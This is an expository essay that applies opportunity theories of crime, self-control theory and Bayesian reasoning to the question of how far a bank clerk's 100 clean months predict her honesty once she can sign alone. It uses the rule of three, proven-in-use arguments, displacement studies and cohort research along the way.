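# Opportunity theories of crime and what a clean record shows about trustworthiness

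## What a clean record can and cannot show

Opportunity theories of crime trace much misconduct to the situations people meet, such as an unlocked car, an unattended till, or an account that nobody reconciles. Most criminological theory had asked why some people are more inclined to offend than others. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) argued that this left out the setting. Behaviour comes from the person and the setting together, and nobody can commit a crime without the physical means to carry it out. Employers, parole boards and security officers rely on past conduct when deciding whom to trust, but good behaviour in a setting that gave little opportunity for misconduct may be weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

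Suppose a bank clerk has handled cash under dual control for 100 months with no recorded loss. Starting next month, the bank plans to let her move money from an account on her signature alone, and her manager cites the 100 clean months as the reason.

*Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits at US banks, describes dual control as a procedure in which two or more people are equally accountable for protecting items or records. Each holds one of two keys, or half of a combination. If both guard their part carefully, "only collusion can bypass this control feature". The chapter also advises banks to divide up work so that no one person can dominate a transaction from beginning to end. A sole signatory comes close to having that much control.

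### Three reasons for a clean record

A clean record is one in which no misconduct appears, whether or not any took place. A bank clerk may have one because she would not steal even with the vault open and nobody around, because she never had a real chance to steal, or because she stole and nobody noticed.

Each explanation concerns a different factor. Propensity is how likely a person is to offend when given a particular opportunity, compared with other people. An opportunity is a situation in which a person could commit a given act of misconduct, with its likely gain, effort and risk. Detection probability is the chance that someone notices misconduct and records it. The manager wants to learn about the clerk's propensity, but the clerk's record depends on all three.

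The kind of opportunity matters too. Felson and Clarke stress that opportunities are specific to each crime. Robbing a post office depends on different circumstances from robbing a bank or mugging someone. Taking banknotes from a vault that needs two keys likewise involves different gains and risks from paying a false invoice on one's own signature. The clerk could have worked near a great deal of cash for 100 months without once having the opportunity her new post will offer every day. Her colleague with the other key was also a "capable guardian", the criminologists' term for anyone or anything whose presence discourages an offence. Felson and Clarke point out that co-workers often play this part without intending to.

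The FDIC recommends that banks require all staff to be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because an embezzler usually has to be present to alter records and answer queries. If the clerk's bank enforced such absences, and somebody else did her work in the meantime, it has better reason to believe that no recorded loss means no loss. Many offences are never recorded, and capable insiders hide what they do. As a result, organisations "mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence", as Martin and Mercer (2025) put it in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI.

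The manager's decision is hard because some clerks are opportunists, who behave well only while they expect to lose more from misconduct than they would gain. Under dual control, an opportunist would need an accomplice and would risk her job and prosecution for half the takings, so she counts the cash and goes home, as an honest clerk does. With sole signature, she may expect to gain more than she would lose.

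### What 100 clean months are worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. The probability that a clerk with this record is an opportunist equals the share of opportunists among all clerks (the base rate), times the chance that an opportunist would have this record, divided by the chance that a randomly chosen clerk would have it.

P(opportunist | clean) = P(opportunist) × P(clean | opportunist) ÷ [P(opportunist) × P(clean | opportunist) + P(honest) × P(clean | honest)]

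The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of clerks are opportunists who each steal with probability e in any month under the present controls, that the other 90% never steal, and that every theft goes on the record. An honest clerk is then certain to have a clean record. An opportunist has a clean record after 100 months only if she steals in none of them, which has probability (1 − e)¹⁰⁰.

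| Chance that an opportunist steals in a given month (e) | Opportunists, out of every 100, still clean after 100 months | Opportunists as a share of all clerks with clean records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.001 | about 90 | about 9.1% |
| 0.01 | about 37 | about 3.9% |
| 0.05 | fewer than 1 | about 0.07% |

When e is zero, the manager knows no more about the clerk than he did on the day she started, and even 1,000 clean months would not change that. At one theft in 1,000 months, the record barely changes the figure. At one in 20, it nearly settles the question, because almost no opportunist would keep a clean record that long. The clerk's file is the same in all four rows, but its value as evidence depends on how likely an untrustworthy person was to fail in the same circumstances. The quality of the controls largely determines that likelihood, so a bank with excellent controls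 protects its cash well but learns little about its staff from their clean records.

The calculation assumed that the bank notices every theft. If it notices only a fraction d of them, e × d replaces e. An opportunist who steals in one month out of 20, at a bank that notices one theft in 50, has the same chance of a clean record as one who steals in one month out of 1,000 and is always caught. The manager's estimate is therefore 9.1% again, although a typical opportunist with a clean record at this bank has by now stolen about five times.

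He ultimately needs to know the risk under the new arrangement, so he also has to guess how opportunists behave with sole signature. Suppose they steal with probability 0.2 a month, so that about 93% of them would do so within a year. The chance that the promoted clerk steals in her first year is then about 9.3% if e was zero under dual control, and about 0.06% if e was 0.05.

The clerk's own file doesn't show e, and the bank's experience with its other clerks helps only partly. If 10% of a workforce are opportunists who each steal in one month out of 1,000, the bank has one theft per 10,000 clerks each month. The rate is the same if 1% are opportunists who each steal in one month out of 100. Yet after 100 clean months, the chance that the clerk is an opportunist is about 9.1% in the first workforce and about 0.4% in the second. It therefore matters in practice whether misconduct comes from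 many people who are rarely tempted or from a few who are tempted often, and the bank cannot tell which from theft totals alone.

### The rule of three

Medical statisticians have a shortcut for putting an upper limit on the failure rate after a run without failures, and it needs no base rate. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if n independent trials produce no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths.

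Quigley, Revie and Dawson work through a case with the same numbers as the clerk's in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. A hospital moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors, and the first 100 come to no harm. The rule gives a worst-case risk of 3%. They propose 2/(5n), here 0.4%, as a better single estimate.

For the clerk, the rule gives a ceiling of 3% a month, which compounds to a ceiling of about 31% over a year. The larger problem is that months of employment are only a stand-in for n, which Quigley and colleagues define as the number of opportunities or exposures to the risk. If the question is what the clerk does with money when nobody else has to agree, and the second key-holder was there in all 100 months, then n is zero and the rule can't be applied. If the colleague was careless and left her alone with the open vault in four of the months,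 then n is four, which is too few for the shortcut, and the exact calculation gives a ceiling of 53%.

The clerk's months are also probably not independent, because they share a colleague, a routine and a salary, and whatever kept her honest in one probably kept her honest in the next. Engineers who test software face the same problem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a related problem, which is that a long run of successes may mean only that the inputs were easy, and an assessor needs other evidence to rule this out. For the clerk, such evidence would be rosters, access logs and audit reports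 that show whether she was ever able to take anything.

The rule's ceiling is also a poor number to use in other calculations. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new contrast agent (a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan) with no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Adding the reasonable prior belief that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one lowers the 95% ceiling to 0.11%. They also show that using the rule's "conservative" ceiling can understate another risk. One author's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% when they used the ceiling as the test's false-positive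 rate, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate.

The manager can make the same mistake. If he tries to be careful by using the 3% ceiling as his value for e in Bayes' rule, the chance that the clerk is an opportunist falls to about 0.5%. The cautious choice is a low value for e, because a high one assumes that opportunists steal often under dual control, which makes a clean record look like strong evidence that the clerk is not one.

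### When the conditions change

The manager's reasoning is what engineers call a proven-in-use argument, which uses a component's service in an old setting as evidence that it will work in a new one. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, set out what such an argument needs. The old environment must be typical of the intended use, every failure must be observable and recorded, and the operator must log all the time in use. The clerk's record may well meet the logging requirement, but it doesn't meet the one on environment, and the bank can only hope that every failure was observable and recorded.

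Their best-known example is a piece of guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket. They assume that it worked without error in all 116 missions, since the three launch failures had other causes. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5 and cut back on testing because of its history. The new rocket had much greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a value that had never occurred on the old flights. The value overflowed, and the first flight failed in 1996. The fault had been there throughout, but Ariane 4 had never produced the conditions that would trigger it. For the clerk's manager, this is the case of e = 0.

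Discarding the old record would be an overreaction in many cases. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises both reusing past evidence in full and discarding it. It considers a self-driving car that has driven without failure in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. In its numerical example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season are worth about 120 from the new one, and further driving in the old season adds less and less. Even that figure relies on a favourable assumption that the assessor is 90% confident the car is no more likely to fail in the new season than in the old. The clerk is moving from a setting with few chances to steal into one with many, and her manager has no comparable ground for confidence.

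He therefore doesn't know how many clerks are opportunists or how much their conduct depends on the controls around them. Three views of how character and opportunity combine give different answers. On the first, misconduct follows opportunity. On the second, lasting differences between people decide who offends. On the third, opportunity tempts only some people. The question for each view is what it predicts the clerk will do once she can sign alone, and how much her 100 months count towards that prediction.

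## The view that misconduct follows opportunity

Supporters of the first view hold that the amount of misconduct depends largely on how many chances people get, and that it can change a lot while the people stay the same. They would say that the colleague with the second key did more to protect the vault than the clerk's character did, and they would advise her manager to study the new job before he studies her file.

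### Crime that rose with prosperity

The best-known version of the idea began as an attempt to explain American crime after the Second World War. The reported burglary rate in the United States roughly tripled between 1960 and 1975, and the robbery rate rose even faster. Theories that traced crime to deprivation implied that it should have fallen during the 1960s, because unemployment fell, urban poverty declined and more young people finished high school. In the 1970s, when recessions came and unemployment climbed, the rise in crime slowed.

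In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, the sociologists Cohen and Felson (1979) studied predatory crime, in which an offender takes or damages someone else's person or property. They argued that most such crimes require a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. Crime can therefore increase because everyday life brings these conditions together more often, even if the number of people inclined to commit crimes stays the same. They called this the routine activity approach, since work, school, shopping and leisure largely decide who is at home, who is out among strangers and what is left unwatched.

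A burglar who walked down the same street every weekday morning in 1950 would have found somebody at home in most of the houses, and the most valuable thing inside would have been a heavy piece of furniture. By 1970, half the houses would be empty until five o'clock and many would contain a portable television. The burglar would be no more dishonest than before, but he would pass dozens of good targets instead of two or three.

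To test the idea, Cohen and Felson used a yearly "household activity ratio" to measure how far life had moved out of the home. It adds the number of married women who live with their husbands and have paid work to the number of households without a married couple, then divides the sum by the total number of households. A town of 100 households, with 30 working wives and 25 households without a married couple, scores 0.55. Cohen and Felson reasoned that both kinds of household are left empty more often and that their members spend more time among strangers. People who live alone also tend to buy their own set of easily stolen goods.

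They compared this ratio with the official rates of homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary from 1947 to 1974, and found a positive and statistically significant relationship for all five. The result fits their explanation, but 28 yearly figures from one country cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effects of other changes in American life over the same years. The same limitation applies to Felson and Clarke's claim that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television on sale that year. A different kind of evidence comes from cases in which somebody changed an opportunity and researchers could observe what followed.

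### Changing the setting

Ronald Clarke had reached a similar idea in Britain through research on young people who ran away from training schools, the institutions that then held juvenile offenders. Working in the Home Office research unit in the early 1970s, he and a colleague found that a school's surroundings and regime explained running away better than the personalities and backgrounds of those who ran. In 1976 the unit published the report *Crime as Opportunity*. Critics dismissed it as simplistic, and one reviewer predicted that it would not catch on. The report carefully avoided calling opportunity a cause of crime, a claim Clarke made outright only in 1998, with Felson.

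One of their arguments was that every crime needs an opportunity, whereas many people from bad homes never offend and many from good homes do. They concluded that opportunity is a necessary condition, and so has at least as good a claim as anything else to be a "root cause". But Cohen and Felson's own list of requirements for a crime includes a likely offender, so a willing person is just as necessary. We also cannot tell from a condition being necessary how much crime changes when the condition varies a little.

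Their better argument is about what happens when someone removes an opportunity. If opportunity affects only when and where a determined offender strikes, removing one opportunity should send him to another. If crime falls overall instead, opportunity was part of the cause. Situational crime prevention applies this idea, reducing particular offences by changing the settings in which they occur without trying to change the people.

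It assumes that offenders think before acting, if only for a moment, and give most weight to immediate consequences. According to Felson and Clarke, the usual offender cares more about being stopped on the spot than about being punished later. In 1998 they listed 16 prevention techniques with four aims. The criminologist Richard Wortley had argued that settings can provoke offences as well as permit them, and in 2003 Derek Cornish and Clarke expanded the list to 25 techniques with five aims. The right-hand column below applies each aim to the clerk's bank.

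| Aim | Example | What a bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| More effort | Steering locks on cars | Put two locks on the vault and give the keys to different people |
| More risk | Electronic tags on goods in shops | Have a colleague do the clerk's work while she is away |
| Less reward | Car radios that need a code to work | Cap the size of any single payment |
| Less provocation | Jail telephones that ration each inmate's time, which prevents fights | Settle a grievance over pay quickly |
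| Fewer excuses | Customs declarations | Make the clerk declare any interest in a firm that she pays |

### The gas that lost its poison

The closest thing to an experiment on removing an opportunity concerns suicide, which is not a crime in Britain today but seems as deeply motivated as any crime. Until the 1960s the gas in British homes came from coal and contained a lethal amount of carbon monoxide. In 1958 this gas accounted for almost half of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then began to make gas from oil, which lowered the carbon monoxide content, and later switched to natural gas from the North Sea, which has none. They made both changes to save money, not to prevent suicide, and the timing had nothing to do with how unhappy people were.

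Clarke and his Home Office colleague Pat Mayhew compiled the yearly figures, which Felson and Clarke reproduce. The last column here is the difference between the other two.

| Year | All suicides, England and Wales | By domestic gas | By other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

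Between 1963 and 1975 the total number of suicides fell by 35%, while suicide was generally rising elsewhere in Europe. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that few of those who would have used gas turned to another method, presumably because they found the alternatives more difficult, painful or distasteful. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas.

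The last column shows that deaths by other means rose by 1,275 between 1958 and 1977, almost half as much as gas deaths fell. Kreitman also found a general rise in suicide by other means, and a marked one in some groups. If all of this rise was substitution, removing the gas saved far fewer lives than the fall in gas deaths suggests.

There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, more than half of the rise, 685 deaths, came before 1963, when gas deaths fell by only 269, so most of the early increase must have had another cause. From 1963 to 1975 gas deaths fell by 2,345 while other deaths rose by 324, about one for every seven. Second, unemployment was climbing for much of the period. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that it correlated at +0.88 with suicides by means other than gas between 1955 and 1980 (a perfect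 match would be +1). Part of the later rise may therefore reflect economic hardship, though a correlation between two national series is weak evidence, for the reason that applied to Cohen and Felson's. The amount of substitution remains uncertain, but it was clearly well short of complete.

### Locks, immobilisers and helmets

Car theft provides evidence about an ordinary crime. Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older cars that lacked them. West Germany required them on old and new cars alike, and thefts fell at once and stayed down. Critics of the Home Office researchers thought the two results could support either side of the argument. The researchers saw no conflict, because British thieves could easily find a car without a steering lock nearby and German thieves could not.

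The electronic immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting without the right key, gave researchers another chance to study this. The European Union made the device compulsory for new cars from 1998, so whether a car had one depended heavily on its year of manufacture. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used this in *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016) to compare thefts of Dutch cars. They found a substantial overall reduction in theft, even after allowing for thieves who switched to cars without the device. This is stronger evidence than a falling national total, because car theft was declining in many countries, possibly for other reasons such as policing or the price of spare parts.

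A motorcycle helmet law had a similar effect by accident. West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without a helmet in 1980, so a thief who came across an unattended motorcycle now needed a helmet with him to avoid drawing attention. Felson and Clarke report that motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Over the same years, car thefts rose by about 6,100, and bicycle thefts were lower in 1986 than in 1980. Even if would-be motorcycle thieves committed all the additional car thefts, about 94% of the reduction would remain. Many of these thieves evidently had not set out that day to steal a motorcycle.

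### Whether the crime simply moves

The standard objection is displacement, meaning that when one opportunity closes, offenders move to another place, time, target, method or kind of crime. People who think displacement is inevitable assume that each offender will commit a fixed amount of crime. Felson and Clarke reply that offenders shift only when it is worth the trouble. For example, a casual shoplifter will not start robbing pensioners of their groceries because a supermarket has improved its security.

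They also warn that what looks like displacement can be something else. The London Underground altered its ticket machines to reject fake 50p coins, and fake £1 coins then began to appear. Officials feared that they had only moved the problem and made it worse. But any schoolboy could make the 50p fakes, while the £1 fakes took metalworking skill and equipment and appeared at stations that had not had the 50p problem. There were fewer than 3,500 £1 fakes a month, against nearly 95,000 50p fakes at their peak.

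A Dutch review that Felson and Clarke cite found no sign of displacement in 22 of 55 studies, and in the other 33 the displaced crime never equalled the crime prevented. In *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational prevention, containing 574 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. The opposite effect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27%. It occurs when crime also falls beyond the reach of the measure. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the two effects, the displaced crime tended to be smaller than the reduction.

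According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, these percentages are only a general guide, based on two reviewers' judgments of whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Because each check counts equally, a small car park has the same weight as a whole city.

Later reviews looked mainly at policing. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* gathered 43 studies of measures in medium-sized or large areas and concluded that displacement was not common. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* pooled 40 tests around small places where police had concentrated their efforts, and on balance these favoured diffusion of benefits over displacement. The best reason for caution is that most of the tests in the second review checked only whether crime had moved nearby soon afterwards. If displacement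 were complete, some of the crime would move to places or categories that nobody was measuring, or spread too thinly to distinguish from ordinary variation. Crime of another kind, committed by the same person, is especially hard to trace. For example, a clerk who cannot get into the vault alone might pad her expenses instead, and an evaluation of the vault's locks would not detect it.

The evidence therefore rules out the idea that offenders always find another way to offend, at least for the kinds of crime researchers have studied most. It is weaker on how often a particular person finds one.

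Diffusion suggests that an employee's clean record may depend on what she believes about the controls, a point the reviews do not discuss. Felson and Clarke describe an electronics retailer in New Jersey that began a daily count of the most valuable goods in its warehouse. Thefts of those goods fell sharply, and so did thefts of goods that nobody was counting, because people seem to have assumed that the control covered more than it did. The effect can fade, as it did after Britain introduced the breathalyser and drivers gradually learned that the police were still unlikely to stop them. An employee may also come to know the controls better the longer she stays.

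### How much crime, and who commits it

Discussions of opportunity often combine two claims. The first is that opportunity affects how much crime occurs. The second is that it affects who offends, so a person who looks honest in one setting may steal in another. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the first claim.

Cohen and Felson took the likely offender as given and studied changes in the other two elements. That was reasonable for studying national trends, but it means their results cannot show whether a person's inclination matters. Suppose a town has 200 burglaries a year. Perhaps 1,000 residents each commit one every five years, or 50 residents each commit four a year and the rest commit none. If the number of empty houses doubles and everyone with an inclination takes twice as many chances, the town has 400 burglaries either way. The bank's theft totals had the same limitation.

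Some people who hold this view accept this division of labour. Weisburd (1997), in *Reorienting Crime Prevention Research and Policy*, urged criminologists to shift their focus from the causes of criminality to the context of crime. Someone can agree with him and still believe, as self-control theorists do, that lasting differences between people determine who will take a given opportunity.

Felson and Clarke write that a shop that makes theft easy causes more of it in two ways, by drawing more people into shoplifting and by letting each shoplifter steal more efficiently. Only the first turns more people into thieves. They also cite the Dutch criminologist Jan van Dijk, who noticed that victims of bicycle theft sometimes stole a replacement, and that the new victims might do the same. If one theft can lead a series of victims to steal, the line between offenders and everybody else cannot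 be very firm.

Clarke later stated the stronger claim in full, arguing that people with no existing disposition to crime can be drawn into it when opportunities multiply. He also argued that generally law-abiding people can be drawn into a particular offence if they keep meeting easy chances to commit it, especially at work, and that opportunity matters more than disposition at the moment of decision. He acknowledged that the evidence for these claims needed strengthening.

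The studies above give them some support. The gas figures fell in every age and sex group, so the effect was not limited to one kind of person, although the averages could hide large differences within each group. The training-school study goes further because it directly compared the influence of settings and personalities, and found that settings mattered more. But everyone in it was a juvenile in custody, and running away from an institution is very different from stealing from an employer. Neither study followed people with clean records into a setting with more temptation, which is what the manager needs to know.

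### What the view predicts for the clerk

Everyone who holds this view would expect the promotion to raise the risk of theft. Felson and Clarke judge a target by its value, its inertia (how hard it is to move), its visibility and how easy it is to access. Money in an account that the clerk controls is an attractive target by all four measures. It is worth a great deal and weighs nothing, and she sees the balance every workday and can release the money with her own signature. After the promotion, she will also no longer have a co-worker beside her.

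They differ on how much her 100 clean months show. On the modest claim, that opportunity governs how much crime occurs, the months show little because she spent them without the opportunity in question. The manager still can't tell whether she is an opportunist, and his estimate stays at the 10% he began with, as in the first row of the earlier table. The modest claim gives him no way to improve that estimate because it doesn't cover how clerks differ.

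On the strong claim, clerks differ too little for her record to reveal much, even if she had faced temptation before. The manager should ask how often people steal when they can sign alone and face similar checks. Suppose 3 of every 100 previous sole signatories stole within a year. His best estimate for this clerk is then 3%, and it would be about the same for a colleague with a single clean month. A bank might find evidence against the strong claim if sole signatories with long clean records stole much less often than those with short ones, after allowing for the work they did and the checks they faced. That would mean something about the person was carrying over from the old job to the new one.

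Both claims lead to the same practical advice. Felson and Clarke recommend multiple signatories and independent auditors to guard against large frauds within organisations. The manager could let the clerk sign alone for small sums, require a second signature above a limit, and have someone outside her department check the payments. He would do this for any candidate, and if the strong claim is true, he would have little reason to prefer one candidate's clean record to another's.

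## The view that lasting differences between people decide who offends

Supporters of the second view agree that a clerk who can sign alone has a chance to steal. But they expect most clerks not to steal and a few to misbehave in almost any job, so they would advise the manager to assess the clerk before the job.

### Low self-control as a common cause

The best-known version of this view comes from *A General Theory of Crime*, in which Gottfredson and Hirschi (1990) argued that a lack of self-control is common to all crime. In their theory, people with low self-control don't consider the long-term consequences of what they do, as people with high self-control do. They argued that people learn self-control early in life and that it is very hard to change afterwards.

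*Low Self-Control, Social Bonds, and Crime* (Wright, Caspi and colleagues, 1999) sets out the theory in more detail before testing it. According to the theory, low self-control comes from lax and inattentive parenting. Children who have it act on impulse, give up easily, take risks and lash out when provoked. When they are older, they are more likely to take opportunities for crime, although Wright and colleagues complain that the theory is vague about what those opportunities are.

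Gottfredson and Hirschi claim only that a person's self-control is stable relative to other people's. Offending rises in the teens and falls afterwards, so most people commit fewer crimes at 40 than at 17. But if one boy offends more than his classmate at 17, he should still offend more at 40. Gottfredson and Hirschi also argue that jobs, marriages and friends do little to change this ranking after childhood. In their view, unemployment and delinquent friends are correlated with crime because low self-control leads to all three.

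Gottfredson and Hirschi based part of their case on the versatility of offenders. Someone who steals cars is also more likely than other people to shoplift, get into fights and take drugs. If each offence had its own cause, such as a skill learned from other car thieves, we would expect offenders to specialise. They concluded that these acts have a common source, because all offer quick gratification with harmful consequences later. They included behaviour that is not criminal among these acts, such as smoking, drinking and having accidents.

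Versatile offenders, who commit many kinds of crime, are a problem for the strong claim that opportunity decides who offends. Felson and Clarke stressed that each kind of crime needs its own circumstances, so if someone offends in many different circumstances, something about them probably contributes to it. A supporter of the opportunity view could answer that some people's lives are full of opportunities, for example because they are out late with nobody watching. Gottfredson and Hirschi would reply that low self-control leads people into such lives.

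### Half the offences from 6% of the boys

The classic evidence that a few people commit much of the crime is *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), in which Wolfgang, Figlio and Sellin traced 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from age 10 to 18. The police had recorded 10,214 offences by them. About 65% of the boys had no recorded offence, and the 627 boys (about 6%) with five or more accounted for 52% of the total.

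Chance alone would produce some concentration, but far less than this. If the offences had been spread among the boys at random, only about 40 boys would have had five or more, and about 36% would have had none. The boys, or their circumstances, must have differed a great deal. Police records can't show whether the difference was in self-control, the streets where the boys lived or how closely the police watched them. A first offence may also have made later ones more likely.

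If theft in banks is as concentrated as crime was in Philadelphia, a few clerks who steal often commit most of it, and in that case a clean record is most reassuring.

### Children rated before they could offend

Gottfredson and Hirschi recognised the manager's problem. In a passage quoted by Wright and colleagues, they describe the difficulty of measuring "criminal tendencies independent of opportunity to commit criminal acts". Their solution was to measure the tendency in childhood, before crime is possible, and then see who offends.

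Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, followed 1,037 children born in the city in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves reported on traits such as impulsiveness, restlessness and lack of persistence at five ages between 3 and 11. The researchers later searched court records in New Zealand and Australia. *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) reports the results up to age 32.

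By then 24% of the group had a criminal conviction. Moffitt and Ross (2011), in *Comments on "Crime and the Family"*, give rates of 13% for the fifth with the highest childhood self-control and 43% for the fifth with the lowest. The link remained after they allowed for social class and IQ. About 96% of the group stayed in the study, so the people whose lives had gone worst had not dropped out.

Families differ in many ways besides class, so the researchers also compared siblings, using 504 pairs of non-identical British twins of the same sex. The twin with poorer self-control at age 5 was more likely at 12 to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially. Things the twins shared, such as their parents' income, can't explain this, but other differences between them might. The twins were also too young for the study to measure adult crime.

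The Dunedin figures also show that a clean criminal record is weak evidence of self-control. Of the fifth of children with the least self-control, 57% had no conviction by age 32. Having no conviction at that age therefore lowers the chance that someone came from that fifth only slightly, from 20% to about 15%.

### How strong the link is

Pratt and Cullen (2000), in *Empirical Status of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory of Crime*, pooled 21 studies of 49,727 people and found a correlation above 0.20 between low self-control and crime, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This made low self-control one of the strongest known correlates of crime. Contrary to the theory, the correlation was weaker in studies that followed people over time, and what people learned from those around them was still related to crime.

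*It's Time* (Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley, 2017) pooled 99 studies of low self-control and deviance published between 2000 and 2010. The average correlation was 0.415 in studies that measured everything at one time and 0.345 in studies that followed people over time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vazsonyi and colleagues call these figures upper limits because they raised each correlation to correct for unreliable questionnaires. Without that correction, the first figure would be roughly 0.3. *Taking Stock of Self-Control* (De Ridder, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, 2012) covered a wider range of behaviour with fewer scales and found correlations with deviance of only 0.15 to 0.25.

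If a single tendency lies behind many kinds of misconduct, it should predict all of them about equally well. Vazsonyi and colleagues' averages for different kinds of misconduct vary, but not greatly.

| Kind of misconduct | Number of results pooled | Average correlation with low self-control |
|---|---|---|
| General deviance | 37 | 0.44 |
| Physical violence | 25 | 0.43 |
| Dishonesty at school or work | 10 | 0.41 |
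| Crime | 17 | 0.38 |
| Substance use | 28 | 0.37 |
| Theft | 11 | 0.31 |

A different method, which gives the largest samples much more weight, produces a wider range of correlations, from 0.56 for general deviance to 0.30 for dishonesty. The manager is worried about theft, and its correlation of 0.31 means that self-control accounts for about 10% of the variation in it. Self-control is therefore useful for estimating theft across a group of clerks, but it is a poor basis for certainty about any one of them.

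### Whether the measure is circular

Critics have argued since 1991 that the theory is circular. Some researchers measure self-control by asking people whether they drink, smoke or drive drunk, and use the answers to predict other misbehaviour. The result may show only that people who misbehave in one way also misbehave in others. This objection is harder to answer because Gottfredson and Hirschi prefer measures of behaviour to measures of attitude.

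Pratt and Cullen found that the link holds however researchers measure self-control, which partly answers this objection. The Dunedin data provide a better answer because adults rated the children years before the crimes. One of the childhood scales covered fighting and bullying, which are close to the crimes it was supposed to predict. But Wright and colleagues found that this scale correlated at 0.17 with self-reported crime at 21, while parents' and teachers' ratings of plain impulsiveness correlated at 0.19. The link therefore doesn't depend on counting early misbehaviour as low self-control.

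Self-control may not be a single trait, though. Levander and Torstensson Levander (2024), in *Self-control in criminology*, analysed the answers of 411 eighteen-year-olds from Malmö, Sweden. Questions about self-regulation fell into four groups, two related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and two to aggression, and questions about morality formed a fifth. An employer who hears that a clerk has good self-control may therefore not know which kind the clerk has.

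### How lasting the differences are

Evidence on the stability of self-control is mixed. Vazsonyi and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 children whose rank order in self-control stayed stable from preschool to fifth grade, and another that followed people from age 10 to 25 and found that self-control was unstable. According to Duke University's *A gradient of childhood-self control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), a factsheet on the Dunedin research, children whose self-control improved had better adult outcomes than their early scores predicted.

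Self-control also predicts crime less strongly over longer periods. In Wright and colleagues' analysis, childhood self-control correlated at 0.21 with crime at 21, while self-control between 15 and 18 correlated at 0.45. Part of the gap may arise because young people reported on both their later self-control and their crimes. Still, if people's ranking in self-control were fixed by age 10, we would expect the childhood ratings to predict crime better than this. Jarrett (2011) noted in *Childhood self-control linked with multiple outcomes at age 32*, his summary of the Dunedin work, that ratings from age 3 alone still predicted adult outcomes, but much more weakly.

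### Whether offending changes the offender

Criminologists have two explanations for why people who have offended before are more likely to offend again. One is population heterogeneity, meaning that people differed all along and past offences merely reveal those differences. The other is state dependence, meaning that an offence changes the person or his circumstances, for example if he loses his job or makes new friends because of it.

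The distinction affects what a clean record shows. Two hypothetical banks give all their clerks the same opportunities to steal every year. At the first, 10% of clerks have a 50% chance of stealing each year and the rest never steal. At the second, every clerk has a 5% chance each year until their first theft, after which the chance rises to 50%.

| | Bank where clerks differ | Bank where theft changes clerks |
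|---|---|---|
| Clerks who steal in the first year | 5% | 5% |
| Of those, share who steal in the second year | 50% | 50% |
| Clerks clean for one year who steal in the next | 2.6% | 5% |
| Clerks clean for five years who steal in the next | 0.2% | 5% |

Clerks who have stolen before are equally risky at both banks. A clean record is very reassuring at the first bank, but it gives no reassurance at the second because it shows only that the clerk has not started stealing yet.

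Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by estimating how much people differ in unmeasured ways. Nagin and Paternoster (1991), in *On the Relationship of Past to Future Participation in Delinquency*, followed high school students and found that past offending raised later offending even after adjusting for these differences. Nagin and Farrington (1992) followed working-class boys up to their early thirties and found that lasting differences explained most of the link between past and later offending. The first study relied on students' own reports and the second on convictions, and both had to infer differences they could not observe.

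Wright and colleagues had the advantage of ratings of self-control from childhood. They took 16 measures of people's ties to friends, school, work, parents and partners, and calculated how much each one's link with crime at 21 shrank after controlling for these ratings. Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory implies that the links should disappear. The typical link shrank by 5.5%, none shrank by more than 13%, and all remained statistically significant. Imperfect ratings would leave some of each link in place even if the theory were true, but probably not this much.

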